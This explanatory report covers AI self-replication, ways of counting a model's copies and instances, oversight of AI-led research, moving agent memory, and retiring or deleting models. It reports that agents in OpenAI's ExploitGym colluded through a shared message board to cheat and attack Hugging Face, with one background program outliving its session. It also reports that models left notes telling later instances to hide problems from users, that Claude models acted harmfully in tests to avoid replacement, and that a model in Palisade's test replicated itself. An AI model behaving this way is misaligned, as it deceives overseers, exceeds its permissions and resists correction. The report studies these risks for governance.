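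Chips and payment remain the most serious obstacles for a large model. For each copy, an agent would have to steal access to data-centre chips or pay someone who may ask for identification. Household devices avoid both problems but are too slow and too small for the models that currently succeed. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that, for now, "the floor and the ceiling do not cross", meaning that the smallest model that can manage the whole process is still larger than the largest one these devices can run.

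Internet providers could also slow the spread. When one provider cut off customers whose devices had the Mirai botnet's software and told them why, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. To grow despite the faster clean-up, a replicator would have to multiply more than 12.5 times in 14 days (1 ÷ 0.08), which means doubling in less than about 3.8 days:

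14 ÷ log₂ 12.5 ≈ 3.8

Without the notices, a replicator could still grow even if it doubled only every seven days. This calculation assumes that clean-up would work equally well on a new kind of infection and that no device is infected twice. Even so, it suggests that ordinary measures could contain a slow replicator if providers acted early.

A leading closed model is therefore unlikely in the near future to copy its own weights out of a data centre and sustain itself on stolen chips, unless its developer's security is poor. A much more plausible danger is that someone deliberately releases a small open-weight model onto badly protected devices, and the developer's custody controls would not prevent that.

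### Proposed limits

Scientists from China and Western countries proposed a limit on AI self-replication at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Under their proposal, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

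The statement is very strict because the words "be able to" forbid the ability to self-copy, not just the act. A developer would have to show that its model couldn't copy itself even if it tried. Qwen3.6-27B seems to have failed this standard in Palisade's test, because it installed Qwen's weights without human help once the test began. Opus 4.6 arguably did not, because it installed a model much weaker than itself. This is odd, since Opus was much better at breaking into machines.

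The Beijing statement has no legal force. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published later in 2024, names self-replication as one way AI could escape human control. The framework is guidance, and it doesn't specify who would have to approve a copy.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all once treated unassisted self-replication as one of the most severe risks in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved it to a list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds that trigger safeguards, but kept such thresholds for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model also depends on automated research, not on copying. This focus on self-improvement and automated research makes sense for closed models with well-protected weights, because their developers already use them to help build successors. But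 it means developers pay less formal attention to models' ability to spread, which has improved quickly in the tests.

### When the model leads the research

The other half of the Beijing statement, on improvement, is harder to apply because developers want AI to help with it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervise Claude at this level, which the company calls AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on Claude's judgment of its own work.

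Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reported in June 2026 that no AI system could yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects AI to be able to advance itself without human involvement sooner than many people think. The company cites both tests and its own experience. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from reproducing the results of roughly 20% of the papers in CORE-Bench to solving nearly all of the test in about 15 months. CORE-Bench supplies the papers' original code and data.

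Other developers describe a similar division of labour. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the Chinese company MiniMax says its M2.7 model handled 30–50% of the workflow of a team that trains its models, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In one experiment, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving another model's coding performance. It chose the changes, tested them and decided which to keep. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its own tests, but outsiders can't check that figure or tell which decisions the company considered critical.

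All of this work arguably has human approval, since people start the projects and can stop them. But that approval could mean that a manager reads every change before it takes effect, or that the manager approves a project on Monday and looks at the finished model on Friday. The Beijing statement's wording would permit both, but only the first gives the manager a good chance of noticing a mistake while the work is under way.

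The amount of work already makes the first kind difficult. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, and engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spends the same time on review as before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention. Automated checks can make up for some of that, but if a developer uses the same model to write and check the code, the model may miss errors in review that it also missed while writing.

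A useful approval rule would therefore apply to a few decisions that are hard to reverse. Someone who hasn't worked on the project could approve each new set of weights before it powers the company's agents, and again before those agents use it to train the next model. The first approval matters because, in Irregular's experiment, the replacement changed the agent itself as well as the product. Developers could allow far more freedom for experiments on small models that never leave a test environment, much as they already plan safety cases for the largest training runs.

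The approver also needs evidence the model didn't select. If Claude has led the work, it has probably written the code, run many of the tests and drafted the report on the results. OpenAI's 27 summaries came from models that were supposed to give the next instance an accurate account of their work. An approver who reads only the model's report could get the same kind of account, so at least some of the tests should come from people or systems the model can't influence.

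## How are instances counted?

Someone who approves a new set of weights approves one model, but a week later that model may be running as thousands of instances. A security officer and an accident investigator could both correctly report counts for the same system on the same day that differ a thousandfold, because they need to count different things.

### A unit for each purpose

Most laws count models, which makes sense for decisions about training and release. But securing the weights requires counting stored copies, because a thief needs only one. The company has to know about every disk that holds the files, including unused backups.

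Stored copies do no work until someone loads them onto chips. Anyone who wants to know a system's capacity, for instance how many computers it could attack at once, should therefore count replicas and the sessions each can serve.

A team trying to contain an incident has to find the particular sessions involved, because switching off a replica interrupts every session on it, including harmless ones, and a misbehaving agent can resume on another replica if its memory state is stored elsewhere. The team therefore needs to know which sessions share notes, instructions or passwords with the one that went wrong.

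For liability, the link between an act and a responsible party matters more than the number of instances. Suppose a bank's loan agent starts nine helpers and wrongly rejects an applicant. Ten sessions took part, but the applicant has one complaint against one bank. A court would want to know which agent made the decision, who ran it, and which weights and runtime package it used.

### One model, five counts

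At 8 bits per parameter, the 1.05-terabyte model just fits on 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which leaves only 70 gigabytes for everything else. In practice an operator would probably use 16, because servers commonly contain eight chips. With 758 chips, just enough to exceed the threshold in the November export rule, the operator could run:

758 ÷ 16 = 47.4, or 47 complete replicas

If each replica serves 50 sessions at a time, the total is:

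47 × 50 = 2,350 sessions

The number of stored copies depends on how the operator sets up the system. There might be a master copy, a backup and one copy in the data centre's file store. If the servers behind each replica also keep the files on their own disks to restart quickly, there are 47 more copies. The number of agents depends on whether helpers count. If all the sessions belong to teams of one lead agent and nine helpers, there are 2,350 agents including helpers, or 235 counting only the leads.

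| Unit | Count | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Approving training and release |
| Stored copy | 3 to 50 | Custody |
| Replica | 47 | Capacity |
| Session | 2,350 | Containing an incident |
| Agent | 235 or 2,350 | Liability |

Fifty sessions per replica is an assumption, and memory is one limit on the number. Once the weights are loaded, 16 chips have 230 gigabytes left (1,280 − 1,050). The serving code keeps a cache for each session, so 50 sessions can have 4.6 gigabytes each. The next table varies the setup, ignoring the serving code's own memory use and any limit on speed.

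| Setup on 758 chips | Replicas | Sessions per replica | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips per replica, 8-bit weights | 47 | 50 | 2,350 |
| 14 chips per replica, 8-bit weights | 54 | 15 | 810 |
| 8 chips per replica, 4-bit weights | 94 | 25 | 2,350 |
| 16 chips per replica, 4-bit weights | 47 | 164 | 7,708 |
| 16 chips per replica, 8-bit weights, 23 GB per session | 47 | 10 | 470 |

Using 14 chips per replica instead of 16 adds seven replicas but removes about two-thirds of the sessions. Compressing the weights and halving the size of each replica doubles the number of replicas without adding any sessions. A regulator told only the number of replicas would think the system had doubled in size in the second case. A legal limit on replicas would also give operators a reason to run fewer, larger ones.

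The count also depends on the period it covers. If a session lasts 20 minutes, the system in the first row handles 169,200 sessions a day (2,350 × 72). Many conversations also sit idle while the user reads or is away, and the operator can move their caches to cheaper memory during that time. If each conversation needs the chips only 5% of the time, 2,350 places are enough for 47,000 open conversations. A useful report of a count would therefore give the unit, the moment or period it covers, and whether it includes idle sessions.

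### What registers list

Public registers mostly list companies, models or products. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register, and the registration identifies the company, its owners and a contact. California has no register of models. Developers there publish transparency reports that give a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not the number of copies.

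The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Each entry gives the provider, the system's trade name and purpose, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities must also register their own use of such a system, which comes closer to a list of deployments. But an authority that runs the system on one server makes the same entry as one that runs it on 500. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

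China's lists come closest to counting products. The country's internet regulator publishes a list of generative AI services that have completed their filing, with each service's name, company and filing number. Local authorities separately register products that call a model someone has already filed, so many entries can use the same model. Each entry may represent anywhere from a few sessions to millions.

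A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable parts list. Companies already use such lists for ordinary software, to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's version, training data and licence. A hospital that learns of a fault in a model could search its lists for every product that contains that model. To find every installation, the hospital would also need an inventory of its computers, because a product has the same parts list however many times the hospital installs it.

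### From a training run to a server

A developer's internal records can be much more detailed. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, describes how its engineers retrained DeepSeek's V4 models for planning and scheduling problems. They recorded two rounds of training, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. At each of these five stages, software writes a manifest, a small file that lists what the stage used and produced. One copy stays with the output and another goes into a central registry. An engineer who sees a surprising test score can then trace it to a deployment, its weight files and the training run that produced them.

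The system keeps a model's identity separate from its name and address on the network. An operator can load a new version under an old name, and customers may not notice, but the manifest stored with the weights still identifies the version. This would help a regulator determine which successor was answering requests on a given day.

Each link in the chain has a confidence label. The label is highest when a later stage directly read the earlier stage's manifest. It is lower when two separate records only name the same folder, because someone could have replaced the files in between. If there isn't enough information to connect two stages, the label is "missing". The link between a deployment and an evaluation is optional, so engineers can still produce test scores that nobody can automatically trace to particular weights.

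The deployment manifest lists an identifier, the training run, the location of the files, the model's public name and its network address, but not the number of replicas. Forty-seven replicas behind one address would have the same manifest as a single replica. Adding the number would help only briefly, because the software writes the manifest at launch and operators add and remove replicas as demand changes. A continuous log would be more useful. *SLAI T-Rex* is therefore a good template for tracing a successor's ancestry but not for counting its copies.

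### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) propose a much smaller unit in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier and make information about it available to the people and systems it deals with. A shop approached by a buying agent could check what kind of system the agent was and whether it had been involved in earlier incidents. This is the right unit for containing an incident, because the shop could report one session instead of blocking everyone who uses the same model.

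Identifiers give a reliable count only if each agent has exactly one, and current practice is far from that. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities in companies outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. But that figure includes service accounts, access tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents, so it doesn't measure how many agents a company runs.

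Kurtz and Krawiecka describe several technologies that could identify agents:

- An agent card, part of a protocol that Google published in 2025, is a file that lists an agent's abilities and how others can authenticate it. A thousand sessions can share one card.
- SPIFFE, an open standard, gives a cryptographic identity to a running piece of software. Operators often give the same identity to every copy of a service.
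- A decentralised identifier needs no central registration authority, so one agent could create a hundred of them.

A count of agent cards or SPIFFE identities would often understate the number of instances, and a count of decentralised identifiers could greatly overstate it. A central issuer could enforce one identifier per agent, but it would then hold a record of every agent's dealings.

Records of delegation may be more useful for liability than a total count of instances. Kurtz and Krawiecka mention a governance model that records each handover between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship. In the bank example, an investigator could trace the rejected loan from the helper that misread a document back to the lead agent and the bank. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz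 and Krawiecka take this as a sign that American standards will follow.

### Why the nuclear balance fails

Inspectors already have a well-tested way to account for dangerous material. Nuclear plants keep a balance for each area that holds plutonium or enriched uranium:

opening stock + made + received − sent − destroyed = closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then measure what is there. Suppose an area starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, makes 20, receives 10 and sends away 30. It should have 100 left. If the inspectors find 92, they have to explain a gap of 8 kilograms, the amount the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Theft always leaves less plutonium than expected, but measurement errors and material stuck in pipes can also cause such gaps.

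Model weights break this rule because sending a copy leaves the original in place. Take a site that starts with three stored copies, makes two, receives one, sends four elsewhere and deletes one. The nuclear formula gives:

3 + 2 + 1 − 4 − 1 = 1

The site has five copies, because the four it sent are still there. The same accounting also gets the total for a whole company wrong. It treats a transfer between two sites as two entries that cancel out, which is correct for plutonium sent between nuclear plants, but a company that sends weights from one data centre to another gains a copy. OpenAI still had the model even after its weights reportedly travelled to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

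It is easy to correct the formula by subtracting only the copies that someone deletes:

opening stock + made + received − deleted = closing stock

This gives the right answer of five, but the balance no longer detects theft. If an employee secretly copies the weights to a private drive, the site still holds five copies, so the inspector finds five and the books balance. An inspection could reveal a lost disk or an unrecorded copy on the premises, but not a copy that has left the site. To detect that, the developer has to monitor copying itself, through approvals and limits on outbound data.

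The original formula still works for chips. If an operator starts with 758 chips, receives 200, sends away 100 and scraps eight, it should have 850. At 16 chips per replica, it can run at most 53 replicas of the large model. A chip missing from one building may be in use in another, so a shortage is a warning. Inspectors could therefore use the nuclear method to calculate the maximum number of replicas, even though it can't track the files.

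### Counting agents after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three work for the AI safety organisations METR (Wijk and Cotra) and Redwood Research (Greenblatt), and spent six days at OpenAI.

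OpenAI counted runs, treating one transcript of an agent's actions and reasoning as one agent. It searched the transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location and found 1,074 runs of an unreleased research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a total of 1,196. The search was simple enough for outsiders to understand, and it didn't depend on what the agents called themselves.

The first set of transcripts OpenAI supplied would have given a much lower number. It contained about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of a break-in. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board, found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of them to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the first set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them the larger set of transcripts.

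They tested this set with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced the message, and six more to the agent but not the action. One remained unexplained. This is strong evidence that the count of 1,200 is nearly complete for the main board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including on another board that had started about five hours earlier, so an agent that used only those places could be missing from the count.

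The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the two sets and flagged those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching for exposed passwords. A stricter definition would give a smaller number. The investigators warn that their AI analysts made mistakes and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model that did the classifying. Still, nobody could have read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days.

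The agents' own names would have been a poor way to count them. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived, took a name that also began with PHASEONE, and received a file of the first one's research. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the second agent as a "fresh, better-resourced successor", but it was a separate run, not a newly trained model. The two are different agents by the investigators' method, although much of the first one's memory carried over to the second.

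After its software environment reset mid-run, one agent found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending. Another agent had started a background program that was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, although the agent may still have been running. Besides stopping the 700 attackers, a response team would therefore have had to find the background programs and block access to the board, which held over 70,000 messages and files that any newly arriving agent could read.

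### Counting agents at work

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". This figure counts agents running at the same time, while the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are a total for several days. If each of Anthropic's agents worked for two hours and another immediately took its place, 360,000 would run in a day.

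Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that most of these agents were actually working. Software that checks agents' actions before they take effect analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If all of them came from 30,000 agents running around the clock, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour:

1,000,000,000 ÷ (30,000 × 24 × 31) ≈ 45

That is a plausible pace for an agent that writes code and runs tests. But the calculation can't show whether helpers count as separate agents, and neither news report gives a definition. If the 30,000 included nine helpers for every lead agent, only 3,000 projects would be under way. The figure comes from Anthropic's own records and excludes its other internal platforms and all of its customers.

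The number of agents is also a poor indicator of how much hardware they use. If Anthropic's models matched the 1.05-terabyte example, running 30,000 sessions at 50 per replica would take 600 replicas and 9,600 chips. At ten per replica, it would take 48,000 chips.

OpenAI measures its agents' working time, which avoids having to define what counts as one agent. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. For every 1,000 people at work, that would be 24,800 agent-hours a day, or about 1,030 agents running continuously. Splitting a ten-hour job among ten agents doesn't change the total, so a company can't lower the figure by reorganising its agents. But a faster model that finishes the same job in half the time appears to do half as much work. Working time is a good measure of how much a developer relies on its agents, but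 a team responding to an attack still needs a list of individual sessions.

### Votes and benefits per head

The count would matter far more if each instance had a claim of its own. In the philosophical essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would happen to familiar rules of equality if some future AI systems had interests that mattered morally. Their argument doesn't require today's models to have such interests.

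Rules such as one person, one vote depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters quickly. Human populations grow over decades, and children become independent adults who may disagree with their parents. A digital person could copy itself in minutes, and the copies would start with the same opinions. If their number doubled every day, a single digital person would become more than a million in 20 days. If each copy had an equal vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win the election.

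Benefits raise the same problem. A government that pays $10,000 a year to each of a million people spends $10 billion. If a million digital people then join the scheme, the government has to double its spending or halve the payment. Their owners or creators could also make copies just to collect the money. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that a society can't give every digital mind an equal claim and also allow unlimited copying.

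A serious objection is that limits on copying work only if people agree on what counts as a new claimant. In the worked example, 758 chips run one model as 47 replicas, with 2,350 sessions in total. If the claimant is the model, nobody gains a vote by copying it, and no limit is necessary. If each session is a claimant, a ban on copying files does very little, because the operator can open new sessions without copying any. Compressing the weights would also raise the number of sessions to 7,708, more than tripling the votes.

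Shulman and Bostrom could reply that the limit should apply to whatever has the morally important interests, even if that is the session. This answers the objection in principle, but officials would then have to regulate the opening of every session, and an owner could still try to change the total by merging or splitting memory states. Officials could avoid counting by fixing the number of votes in advance and making all copies of a voter share one vote. That rule seems fair at first, when the copies are identical, but it is much harder to defend 30 years later, when two copies with different work, friends and opinions would still have half a vote each.

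## What happens to weights and memory when an instance moves or ends?

Copies of a model start out identical but diverge as each builds up its own memory. An operator that moves an instance to another machine or shuts it down has to deal with that memory as well as the weights. The developer usually controls the weights, but the memory may contain a customer's trade secrets, a patient's medical history or an employee's password, so several people can have a claim on it.

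### What a running system stores

The text of the current session is the easiest memory to move, because even a long session of 100,000 tokens takes up only 400 kilobytes.

The serving code also caches the intermediate results of reading that text, so the model doesn't have to process it again for every new token. This cache is far larger than the text, up to 4.6 gigabytes per session when the 1.05-terabyte model runs on 16 chips. It works only with the weights that produced it, so another replica of the same model can use it, but a successor has to read the text from the beginning. Losing the cache adds computing time but destroys no information, because the model can rebuild it from the text.

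Saved notes and logs can outlast the session by months. Fine-tuning can also put information from past sessions into the weights, and that information is then moved or copied along with the weight files.

| Memory state | How to move it | Who usually controls it | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Copy the text | User and deploying company | End the session and delete its history |
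| Cached computation | Copy it to a replica of the same model, or recompute it | Whoever runs the model | Let it expire, often within minutes |
| Saved notes | Copy the file or database | User and deploying company | Delete the notes and any summaries of them |
| Logs | Export the records | Deploying company and developer | Delete them, unless the law requires keeping them |
| Changes trained into the weights | Copy the weights | Developer, or whoever did the fine-tuning | Retrain or delete the model |

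*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives an example policy for an insurance company's assistant that keeps conversation history for 30 days and long-term notes for 180 days, renewed by use. These periods are not legal limits. The policy also covers the semantic cache, which reuses an earlier answer when another user asks nearly the same question. If the company manages this cache badly, it can show one customer's claim number to someone else or keep repeating a deleted document.

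To erase one person's data, the insurer would have to search the history, notes, summaries, cached answers and indexed documents. It couldn't search the weights this way, because no single number in them holds that person's record. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, but Darapaneni and colleagues regard it as a research result that isn't ready for use. They therefore advise against fine-tuning on personal data by default.

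### Rights over stored memory

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which includes an assistant's notes about a user and its guesses. The narrower right to portability lets people transfer to another service, in a machine-readable format, the data they provided, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators count records of a person's activity as data the person provided, but not conclusions a company draws from those records. If an assistant has noted "prefers Telugu" because the user said so and "probably junior" because the model inferred it, the user can see both notes but has the right to transfer only the first to a competitor.

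People can also demand erasure in some cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that justified keeping the data. Companies have no such rights over their trade secrets, so a business that wants its agent's notes back from a provider must rely mainly on its contract.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, found in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model's weights can absorb personal data from its training material even if nobody designed the model to reveal any. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data from the model or obtain it by asking questions, even accidentally. Regulators must decide this case by case, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model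 fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice clearly fails the test.

If the weights contain personal data, every copy does too. A filter that stops a model from giving out home addresses reduces the risk that users will get them by asking, but does nothing against someone who has the files. A company that acquires and uses a copy of such a model is also responsible for its own use. The EDPB expects the company to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law.

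### Moving memory to another product or model

Users can already move memory between the main chatbots, but the methods are crude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt that asks their old service to list everything it has stored about them. They paste the reply into Claude, which picks out the key information. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls ChatGPT's reply to this prompt a summary, so details may be lost both when the old model writes its reply and when the new one processes it.

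Chat-history files are more complete because they contain the original conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload such files from ChatGPT or Claude, which can take up to a day. Business agents are harder to move. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that each system saves and retrieves memory in its own way, so moving an agent means rewriting that logic or translating its files.

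A model may also use another model's notes poorly. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote notes on 48 invented histories, and both then answered 160 questions about each history, using either their own notes or the other's.

| Model answering | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes |
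|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen wrote better notes than Llama, so Llama did better when it inherited Qwen's notes, and Qwen did worse when it inherited Llama's. About 80% of the notes' overall shortfall came from information that the model writing them had lost or damaged, and rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help. When both models filled in records with a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model had written them. But Goyal and Ray had designed that format around the test histories, and an office agent's work would be harder to fit into a fixed format.

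Keeping the original history makes it possible to repair inherited notes. No repair attempted without it restored even 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes. When given the original, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, but Llama never did because it ran out of output space each time. The original history is also the most sensitive thing to keep, since it contains everything the notes left out. Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting it, limiting access and setting a date for its deletion.

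### One agent's notes in two new instances

Suppose a furniture wholesaler has a purchasing agent whose saved notes contain supplier prices, an unfinished order for €8,000, a monthly spending limit of €10,000 and the password to a supplier's website. They also include the mobile number of a sales representative who has since asked the wholesaler to delete it. The wholesaler shuts the agent down and restores its notes in two new instances, one in Lyon running the same model and one in Madrid running a successor.

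If both instances continue from the notes, each may place the order, and the company will buy €16,000 worth of furniture when it needed only €8,000. Each will also treat €10,000 a month as its own spending limit, for a total of €20,000 that no manager has approved.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes migration, replication and forking. Migration moves an agent to a new machine or model, and only the moved agent continues the old one's work. Replication runs the same saved state in several places at once. A fork creates an independent agent with its own identity and private memory. The wholesaler could migrate the old agent to Lyon and create a fork for Madrid that starts with some of the same knowledge.

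| In the notes | Lyon, same model | Madrid, successor model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier prices | Keep | Keep, after testing whether the new model uses them correctly |
| Unfinished order | Resume | Remove |
| €10,000 limit | Keep | Ask a manager to set a new limit |
| Website password | Replace | Issue a separate account |
| Representative's number | Delete | Delete |
| Duty to keep prices confidential | Still applies | Still applies |
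| Approval to use the model | Still valid if the runtime package is the same | Assess the new model |

The company's duties don't depend on which instance does the work. It still owes suppliers whatever its agent lawfully agreed to on its behalf, and the representative's request applies to every copy of her number. After the restoration there are four copies, one each in the old agent's files, the saved file used for the transfer, Lyon's notes and Madrid's notes.

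Permissions and passwords need more care because copying them multiplies what the agents can do. In Zhao and Zhao's procedure, the operator first stops the old instance from accepting work and raises a number that marks which instance has authority, for example from 7 to 8. Systems that check the number then reject anything the old instance sends with a 7. The operator saves the state to a file, which can refer to passwords without containing them. After checking the saved state on the new machine, the operator connects that machine's own credentials and tests the agent before activating it.

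This procedure doesn't stop a copy that has its own working password, because the supplier's website doesn't check the authority number. The wholesaler has to ask the supplier to cancel the old password. Zhao and Zhao tested their system in supervised trials, including one planned interruption and five transfers to another AI service and back. They don't claim that it would work reliably unattended.

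Someone should also read the notes before restoring them. OpenAI's models sometimes left notes telling later instances to hide problems from users, and a purchasing agent's notes could contain similar instructions. It would help to label each note as coming from a person, a document or the model's own inference, as Darapaneni and colleagues recommend. The Madrid agent could then treat the old model's conclusions as information rather than orders.

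### Retired, switched off, withdrawn or deleted

Ending a model's use can leave much of it intact. When a company retires a model from a product, customers can no longer choose it as a normal option. The reference page *Anthropic models* reports that Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Switching a model off stops its replicas but leaves its files in place, which is why Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back within weeks of the June 2026 shutdown.

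The EU's AI Act defines two legal measures, withdrawal and recall, for AI systems, though not separately for models. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get a system back from deployers who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. If a German bank ran a closed model on its own servers, a withdrawal would stop new sales, but only a recall would reach the bank's copy. Neither measure requires the developer to delete its own weights.

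Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of the most advanced models. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

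The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. If a developer offers during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. These powers work best on a hosted model, because the developer can block European customers itself, but the Commission can't use them to retrieve published weights.

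California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that Anthropic wants the state to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but over privacy violations, not dangerous capabilities. In 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the deletion of any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica had collected illegally. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum gave the photo-storage company 90 days to destroy any models it had developed even partly with illegally collected user data.

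This wording could cover successors. If a company trains a model on unlawful photos, fine-tunes it into a second and distils the second into a third, all three arguably originated in part from the photos. EU law focuses more on what a model still contains. The EDPB says regulators may order a company to erase a model if that is proportionate, but should consider whether a less drastic measure, such as retraining, would be enough. If the third model is truly anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't affect its use. The American approach is a stronger deterrent, since a company can't keep the benefit by training a successor, but it could also force the company to delete a useful model that no longer reveals anything about anyone.

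The FTC may order deletion less often in future. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* adds that he considered all options still open. The FTC has also set aside its 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a change in the agency's approach to AI.

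A company may also have to keep evidence that it would otherwise delete. The European Commission ordered the social network X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. A company facing both kinds of order over the same model could take it out of service and store the files securely until the investigation ended.

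### What proof of deletion can show

A company usually proves deletion with a signed statement and a log of the files it removed. These make someone accountable for a false claim, but they cover only the copies the company knew about. If the company encrypted every copy with one key, it can instead destroy the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. This method fails if anyone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

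An inspector can test a particular disk without trusting its owner. Suppose a disk holds 4 terabytes, including the 1.05-terabyte model. The inspector sends 4 terabytes of random data, which the owner must store, and then asks for pieces of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so an owner who secretly kept the weights would have room for only 2.95 terabytes, or about 74% of it. The chance of having 20 randomly chosen pieces is then:

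(2.95 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

Sending the data takes about 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The inspector has to disconnect the disk from other storage first, because the owner could otherwise keep the missing data elsewhere. Even a perfect result applies only to that disk, so it can't rule out another copy, such as one at an employee's home.

Deleting a model also leaves its descendants in place. The inspector could look for them with the statistical test for tracing a model's ancestry, but would have to record the model's answers before the company deletes it.

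### Keeping the weights for good

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The same applies to models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences about future models without promising to act on them.

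Anthropic gives four reasons for trying to soften the effects of retirement:

- Some users value a particular model even when a better one is available.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

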